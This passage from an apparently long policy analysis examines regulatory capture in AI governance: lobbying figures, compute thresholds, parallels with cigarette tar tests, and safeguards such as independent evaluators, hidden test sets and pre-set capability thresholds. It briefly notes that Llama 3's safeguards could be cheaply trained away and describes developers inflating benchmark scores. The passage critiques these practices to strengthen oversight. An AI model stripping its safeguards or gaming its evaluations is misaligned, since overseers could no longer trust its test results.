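| Individual | 2.5 | Fewer |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work, and 38 organizations, only 10 of them businesses, made 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with about 38 percent for universities.

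The paper concludes that public comments alone provide little evidence of information capture. It also notes that companies calling for evidence-based policy cite very little evidence.

The second point is stronger than the first. Information capture is supposed to work through volume, and adjusting a comparison for length removes much of that volume. A company can also supply technical information without citing anything, for example by describing its own unpublished tests, which may be the information officials find hardest to check. Citation counts show who supports their claims with sources, but they are weak evidence of who has an advantage in information.

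The researchers also couldn't tell whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the requests have not led to one.

### Spending shows effort, not effect

AI companies are spending much more on lobbying than they did two years ago. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though a company of Meta's size lobbies on much besides AI.

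Campaign money has grown faster. Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 considered donations an important channel of influence. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors later gave over $180 million to political funds and advocacy groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

These totals don't show what the money was for or what it achieved. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, on subjects that included AI safety standards. A company could lobby for stricter or looser standards, and POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight.

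Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts the fees that Washington lobbyists received for AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million. The groups lobbying on AI include some that stand to lose from it, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which Bloomberg Government says paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year. If a record label and an AI developer each spend $1 million on opposite sides of a copyright bill, total spending rises by $2 million, but the bill may not change.

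Researchers can measure the effect of lobbying more directly when an agency explains its final rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* describes a study of 25 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules on corporate governance and more than 6,000 letters about them. The researchers identified the letters that the SEC cited when it explained a significant change, then checked whether the change went in the direction the letter writer had requested.

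Letters from public companies led to more such changes than letters from academics, and over 95 percent of the companies' letters favored management. When the SEC made a change that favored management and cited a company's letter, that company's share price fell by about 0.7 percent. Investors apparently thought the change would hurt shareholders, whom the rules were meant to protect.

This comes closer to meeting the three-part test than any of the AI studies, because it has a stated purpose, a shift and a link to particular companies. It still isn't proof, since an agency may cite a convenient letter for a change it already wanted to make. Nobody can do the same for AI until agencies have finished enough rules to compare with their drafts.

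### Do compute thresholds serve large developers?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy uses training compute as a proxy for danger because compute is easy to count. Officials never settled on a definition of the harm they wanted to prevent, which Gupta and Reddie call weaponization, so the proxy gradually became the objective. *The LLM Mirage* gives examples of dangerous systems that need little compute, such as the models Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, which are roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models.

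They think this choice of proxy also shifts power. When oversight depends on computers and models that a few firms control, those firms influence what evidence exists and which risks look important. Large firms can also afford the reporting and secure facilities that smaller labs often can't.

Gupta and Reddie's main example of a threshold without a defined harm is a US export rule from January 2025, which limited sales abroad based on chip performance and training compute. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the rule, calling it burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had defined the danger, the department could do this without showing that the danger had fallen. That is plausible, but a new administration had also taken office and might have dropped a well-defined rule just as quickly.

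The claim that thresholds favor incumbents is weaker for the state AI laws because of their $500 million revenue test. Gupta and Reddie would rather test what models can do. That would make regulators more dependent on developers, and Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that companies could shape such tests too unless the evaluators are independent.

Economic research on lobbying could support the worry about large firms. Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to infer companies' positions from over 20,000 American lobbying reports. They found that a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than one at the 25th. The link was strongest where compliance costs were mostly fixed, meaning they don't grow with a company's size. Philip Morris, for example, supported the 2009 tobacco law that ended "light" labels, while smaller cigarette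 makers fought it and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

A $2 million AI audit would take 10 percent of the revenue of a startup earning $20 million, but only 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion. If the audit drives the startup out of business, the large company may gain more from losing a competitor than it pays for the audit.

A desire to drive out startups is a poor explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic's support of Illinois's audit requirement. The $500 million revenue threshold largely prevents the requirement from having that effect, because an audit would cost even the smallest covered company no more than 0.4 percent of its revenue.

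Macedoni and Weinberger also found that, among companies of similar size, those with large physical investments and heavy debt tended to oppose regulation. AI developers are hard to classify this way because their most valuable asset may be knowledge, but they also depend on very expensive data centers.

### Safety and capture as arguments against regulation

Some critics think companies use the language of safety to avoid binding rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) as showing how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. The frameworks developers wrote for themselves fit this description.

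But voluntary standards don't always replace law, and some states have made these frameworks compulsory. Supporters of SB 1047 also argued for it on safety grounds. Safety language seems to weaken regulation when lawmakers use a company's own standard as an excuse to stop legislating rather than as a minimum to build on.

Opponents of regulation can use the charge of capture in a similar way. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to the subtler and longer-lasting danger of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes capture part of its case against a central AI regulator. Its main concern is that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, might use a regulator to protect themselves. It puts less blame on technology companies, which it says have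 rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and says that industry has no need to capture the rules because big business created them. This describes the company frameworks quite well but the 10^26 compute threshold less well, since AI governance researchers had a large part in proposing it, though some of them worked for AI companies.

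Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations of capture. They list the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, among those whose accusations seemed self-serving. They also cite Adler's 2021 study of Boston, where accusations of capture helped legitimize deregulating the taxi and ride-hailing business.

A self-interested warning can still be right, and a central regulator would be an obvious target for lobbyists. But some companies also spend money to prevent one from being created, so having no regulator is not a neutral alternative. The risk of capture counts against a proposed rule only if the captured version would probably be worse than no rule, which Moss and Carpenter suspect is rare.

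### When lobbying carries information

Companies can also influence a decision by telling officials something true and useful. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, studied the American tariffs on Chinese goods that began in 2018. Companies could ask the government to exempt a narrowly defined product, so each request was a small dispute over a category. They filed more than 50,000 requests, and the small staff handling them had to rely heavily on what applicants said.

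| List of taxed goods | Requests | Approved, all companies | Approved, companies that lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,813 | 32.8% | 33.1% |
| Second | 2,869 | 37.4% | 62.8% |
| Third | 30,283 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| Fourth | 8,780 | 6.6% | 10.3% |

Lobbying was associated with more approvals on every list, though the difference on the first was negligible. Favoritism could explain these figures, but so could lobbyists who explained real hardship well. Yan favors the second explanation because approvals also tracked signs of economic harm, such as dependence on Chinese suppliers, and because many companies that lobbied received no exemptions. An exemption also applied to every importer of the product, so a company couldn't keep the benefit from its competitors.

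Yan then built a model of the process and estimated that lobbying reduced the welfare loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent. That estimate depends on the assumption that lobbying can inform officials but can't change how much they favor one group over another, so the model could not have revealed bought influence. The study shows how lobbying might have helped the public, and the approval figures make that plausible but don't rule out favors.

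AI developers similarly know things about their models that officials don't. But the tariff office could compare answers to the same questions across thousands of applications, while an AI regulator hears from only a handful of frontier developers, and few outsiders can check what they say. One of Wei's interviewees described a congressional hearing at which former officials working for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful expertise with points that suited their employer. Much of what AI companies tell lawmakers is probably a similar mix.

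### How AI differs from the older products

AI has no settled test for danger, and experts don't agree on the goals of regulation, so it is much harder to show that AI products have moved away from a rule's purpose. Cigarette makers, by contrast, had an official tar test from 1966, and truck makers knew the required approach angle to the degree, so critics could show how far those products had moved. AI policy is more like cigarette testing before 1966, when nobody had yet fixed the puff size, which is a reason to pay more attention to who writes the first tests.

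The cigarette test's puff settings have hardly changed in sixty years, while leading AI models can reach near-top scores on a hard benchmark in little more than a year. A favorable definition may therefore go out of date before a company gains much from it. But frequent revision gives lobbyists more chances to influence the definition, and makes a self-serving change easier to pass off as an update. Companies also gain more from delay. A delay as long as the peanut butter makers' eight and a half years would cover several generations of AI models, and even one year could cover most of a model's time on the market.

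A cigarette has one use, but the same AI model can write a birthday poem, screen job applicants or look for weaknesses in software. Supplements are therefore a better comparison than trucks, because a pill's category depended partly on what its seller claimed it was for. Lawmakers have to decide whether to classify models or their uses, and developers have an interest in classifying uses because that puts more of the duties on their customers.

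AI developers openly take different sides on bills, so a charge of capture has to name the companies rather than say that "the industry" wanted a rule. This differs less from the older industries than it seems, because they were also divided at times, as the Barclay and peanut butter disputes showed. Rival AI developers may likewise expose one company's trick but keep quiet about a flaw that benefits them all.

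The case against the cigarette companies looks strong largely because lawsuits made their internal documents public. Even so, 27 years passed between the Barclay memo and Kozlowski and colleagues' study of it. Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because most information about the AI industry's influence is not public. Anyone comparing the two industries today has extensive internal documents for only one of them. The lack of proof against AI companies is therefore weak evidence that they have done nothing wrong, but it doesn't justify assuming that their files contain a memo like Barclay's.

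## Safeguards for independent definitions and tests

Governments can guard against capture without first proving it has happened. Most of the safeguards available for AI keep developers from controlling the tests of their own models. Others make a bad definition easier to correct, or help outsiders find out who asked for it. Some American states wrote such safeguards into law in 2026, mostly as options that developers can decline.

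### Who writes the test and who pays for it

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, started a testing program that separates the people who write a test from the developers whose models it scores. Under the program's road map (NIST, 2026), outside experts supply a task and data that nobody else can see, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, and the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety videos, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program therefore does little so far about the catastrophic risks in the state laws.

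The cigarette companies' hold on the committee behind the ISO tar test is a strong argument for this separation. But the Barclay case is an argument for keeping some competitors involved, since rival companies worked out that cigarette's trick within weeks. California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, keeps competitors involved. It requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers have a reason to expose a test that favors a rival, but no reason to expose one that makes all their companies look good. Much will depend on how many seats the safety experts get, which the law leaves to the agency.

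It is harder to separate evaluators financially from the companies they assess. SB 813 lets an evaluator charge the company market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. This rules out direct payment for a favorable result, but the evaluator may still hope for repeat business. An evaluator that earns $2 million for each of two assessments a year has $20 million at stake over five years, even if no contract mentions the result.

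METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it large amounts of free model access. Few evaluators can find enough donors to do the same. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such a fund would end an evaluator's dependence on any one client, but evaluators would still depend on the industry if the Forum also chose who got the work.

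### Access that developers grant

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets conditions on access, payment and recusal for conflicts of interest. Evaluators need such conditions because developers now set most of the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes developers withholding details of their models and demanding results on very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and tensions soon arose over what the evaluators could publish.

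Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for disputes over access:

1. Before testing, the evaluator records a plan with its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs.
2. The body that licenses evaluators checks that the request is proportionate.
3. A company that objects has to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. If evidence is still missing, the evaluator may report that it could not reach a conclusion.

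The last step is probably the most valuable. If missing evidence counted in a company's favor, the company would gain by withholding it, much as supplement makers gain when the FDA has to prove a product is dangerous. Publishing a finding of "insufficient evidence" removes that advantage if customers or regulators count it against the company.

The arbitrator in this plan doesn't exist yet. The European Union comes closer to a right of access. The AI Act mentions access through a model's programming interface and "further appropriate technical means". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft rules that would add access to a model's weights and the computers it runs on, as well as every kind of access the developer's own employees have. These rules concern evaluations for the Commission, so they would not help a university that wanted to test a model on its own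 initiative.

Outside testers can also grow too close to the people they test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contract terms on conflicts of interest and suggests rotating evaluators to reduce the risk of capture. Rotation might prevent cases like that of the aviation inspector who was on close terms with Southwest's management. But it requires more experts, who are scarce. If an assessment takes four experts for a year and each must then stay away for three years, a single developer needs a pool of 16. These experts could test other developers in between, but they would then know one company's secrets while working at another.

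Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff, and that the two groups often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. They want evaluators to spend more time on everyday harms in settings such as hiring and public services. That would bring in people from other fields, but it would also create work for organizations like their own.

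Independent testing also depends on who controls the computers, data, funding and model access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines this question in joint testing by government institutes. Kenya got access through one such exercise, on AI agents, but the public record includes no terms for how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A tester who loses access when an exercise ends can't check whether a fault it found is still present in a later version of the model.

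Voluntary promises leave most of these terms open. In the Paris Call of November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. Frontier Model Forum (2025) had used the same phrase for third-party assessments. The developer will decide what is appropriate unless somebody else has the power to do so.

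### Hidden questions and hidden attempts

NIST's new program keeps its test data secret so that developers can't train on it. FrontierMath showed that secrecy is valuable but can let errors go unnoticed. A test's curator could reduce this risk by letting a few specialists with no stake in the scores inspect the questions in confidence, and by publishing questions after retiring them.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena publish every result, and this remedy would suit other tests too. Publishing just the number of versions tested would also help. If random error has a standard deviation of 10, a reader who knows that a score of 1,315 is the best of ten can subtract the roughly 15 points that luck adds. This correction is too large if the versions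 differ in quality, so publishing all ten scores would be better.

NIST's road map contains no rule on how many versions a developer may submit. The program should have one before its scores start to matter commercially, because each submission reveals a little about the hidden data.

### Guidance on running a benchmark

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run tests, whoever wrote them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and third-party evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science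 (2026), which has ten government members, refers to the draft in its own advice for third-party evaluators.

Good reporting of test conditions would help with benchmarks like ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around the model. Readers who know the conditions can avoid comparing one model's best setting with another's worst. Such reporting would not have helped much with cigarettes, because the test procedure was public and the readings still misled smokers.

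NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication introduced in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely performance on similar ones. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, repeating the test can establish its score on those 100 precisely, but its success rate on other questions of the same kind could still be about 8 percentage points higher or lower. A developer that advertises a 3-point lead on such a test may therefore not have shown which model is better.

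### A standing body to update the standards

Guidance goes out of date, and Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, argue that rigid standards could do more harm than good in a field that changes this fast. They proposed that the EU set up a vetted group of independent researchers to maintain standards for evaluating general-purpose models. The group would promote four qualities:

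- Internal validity: the result is correct for the test itself and doesn't depend on accidents such as how someone worded a question.
- External validity: the result predicts what the model does outside the test.
- Reproducibility: someone who repeats the test under the same conditions gets a consistent result.
- Portability: other institutions can run the test on their own equipment.

Their example of poor external validity is a safety test of Meta's Llama 3. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply train its safeguards away. The old tar test also lacked external validity, though it was reproducible and portable.

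Paskov and colleagues suggest two bodies that could host the taskforce, both created by the AI Act: a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum. The panel looks like the better choice because CEN, whose AI standards committee draws many of its members from industry, has a permanent seat on the forum.

Expertise alone may not be enough. ISO published a more demanding cigarette test in 2018, but European law kept the old one. A taskforce that can only advise could be ignored in the same way, but giving it the power to change binding rules would give interested parties a strong reason to lobby it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created an AI standards and safety commission, which would have been more powerful than working groups. The final law doesn't include the commission.

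### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that the government set the results it wants and let private companies work out how to achieve them. A legislature might require, for example, that AI hiring tools not discriminate. Private regulators would get licenses by showing that their methods achieve this, and every company using such a tool would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would audit them. Hadfield and Clark hope this would attract investment in better ways of monitoring AI while leaving choices about values to elected officials. Clark works for Anthropic, which could become a customer of such regulators.

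No American law goes this far. Several laws and bills would license outside bodies to assess AI, but these bodies would mostly check systems rather than regulate companies. The details for California come from the law itself, and the rest come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| | Status | Who approves the outside bodies | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No |
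| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | No |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes, the very largest, twice a year |

A companion California law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports. Developers may still have a reason to use the voluntary programs. In Connecticut, a company that passes an assessment can use it as evidence if someone sues. In California, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant in court but not conclusive.

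Some banks chose their legal form to get a lenient regulator, and AI developers could choose among private regulators in the same way. Suppose two private regulators each charge $2 million to examine a model. One delays 20 percent of the models it examines and the other delays 5 percent, and each delay costs the developer $50 million. The strict regulator then costs the developer an average of $12 million per model and the lenient one $4.5 million, so the lenient one could charge $7 million more and still win the business.

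Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit private regulators against the results it asked for. That could work well for fraud or hiring, where thousands of decisions a day soon reveal a bad regulator, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes. If the strict regulator's customers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and the lenient regulator's have a 1 in 100 chance, the strict one will get through ten years without a disaster about 99 percent of the time and the lenient one about 90 percent. The government would probably see no disasters under either regulator. It would have to inspect their methods instead, which takes the technical expertise that the plan was supposed to let it do without.

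### Several criteria and a duty to update them

California's expert group and the Center for Data Innovation both wanted lawmakers to be able to consider more than training compute. A definition with several criteria is harder to design around only if legislators combine the criteria correctly. The light-truck rule required a vehicle to meet four of five ground-clearance measures, so carmakers could skip the most expensive one. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying under either one.

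If a law covers any model that exceeds 10^26 FLOP *or* shows a dangerous ability in tests, a developer can't avoid the law by training a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, as it could if the law required both conditions. The "or" version covers more models and costs more to administer. It also depends on a capability test, which again raises the question of who writes the test.

Someone also needs to revise the criteria. SB 813 requires the state agency to review its criteria regularly and change them as technology and best practices develop. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, discusses the same problem in SB 53: lawmakers who act too early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting can leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives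 public bodies the means to check what they say.

California still has to decide much of this in practice, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues expect these early choices to shape the state's approach for years. They also think the state needs stronger evaluators and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The need for information is relevant to the law's narrow rule for reporting stolen weights.

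The Carnegie report also shows how small this field is. Since working on it, one member of the writing group has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, while another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit it. But a state that wants advisers with no past or future ties to developers will have few to choose from.

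The power to update a standard can itself become a target, as when spending riders froze the light-truck standard. A fixed review schedule, with a published explanation whenever officials leave a criterion unchanged, would make such a freeze more visible, although it couldn't stop a legislature from imposing one.

Updating also takes money and attention, and benchmark makers often have neither. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026) interviewed five people in universities and companies who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They knew that questions leak into training data and that ideas of harm change, but updates were expensive and brought little reward. They also rarely learned whether anyone was using their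 work. One had meant to improve a benchmark but lost the incentive because no one gave feedback.

The interviewees who worked in industry used internal tests, attacks on their own models, user logs and complaints to decide whether their products were safe, rather than relying on published benchmarks. They could revise these internal methods continually. One interviewee thought companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity.

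The five interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and social media, so they can't represent the field, and none was working on weapons or cyberattacks. Still, the interviews are a reason not to write a public benchmark into law without paying someone to maintain it. Li and colleagues suggest that NIST or a similar body collect information on how people use benchmarks and share it with the makers, and that universities and companies agree on when to retire a benchmark. One interviewee already gives each dataset an estimated expiration date. Lawmakers could do the same for any test a rule depends on.

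### A record of who asked for what

AI definitions rarely have a public record like the letters that the SEC cites when it explains its rules. The legislature's correspondence on SB 53 is secret, and NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, although it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. Some commenters published their own, including civil rights groups in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and researchers in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Readers therefore have only the comments that commenters chose to publish. In August 2026, NIST (2026) told commenters on a later draft that it might release their comments.

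The most useful record would be a table that lists, for each change, the old wording, the new wording, everyone who asked for the change and the official reason. Such a table for SB 53 would probably show who wanted developers to report a theft only after an injury. SB 813 requires the state agency to report its working groups' findings to the legislature, and the agency could include such a table without a new law.

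If officials publish requests for changes to a definition, companies may hold back technical details that their rivals could read, and lobbyists may make their requests by telephone. Officials could withhold trade secrets while still naming the company and the change it wanted, and they could log calls as well as letters. The European Parliament's register of meetings shows that logging is possible, but it records only who met whom, not what wording they discussed.

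### What a developer can do on its own

A developer doesn't have to wait for any of these laws. It could:

- say who paid for a benchmark, and who could see the answers, when it announces a score, which would have spared OpenAI and Epoch AI most of the trouble over FrontierMath;
- fix a capability threshold and a test plan before testing, and leave a dated copy with an outsider if publishing them would be dangerous;
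- publish the scores of every version it tested;
- publish its results under both the old and the new wording when it changes a threshold, as Anthropic could have done in July 2026;
- let evaluators publish their conclusions without its approval, apart from removing material that creates a security risk.

Setting the threshold before testing takes little effort and helps a lot. If a company decides in advance that a model needs extra safeguards once it completes 50 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, a model that scores 58 percent needs them. If the company chooses the threshold after seeing the score, it can find respectable reasons to set it at 60 percent and avoid adding the safeguards. The company should still be able to correct a threshold that turns out to be wrong, but it would have to explain the correction to people who had seen the original.

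Some of these steps put an honest developer at a disadvantage. In the example of ten versions, a company that reported its average score would appear about 15 points behind an equally good rival that reported only its best. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, as R.J. Reynolds did when it complained to the FTC about Barclay.
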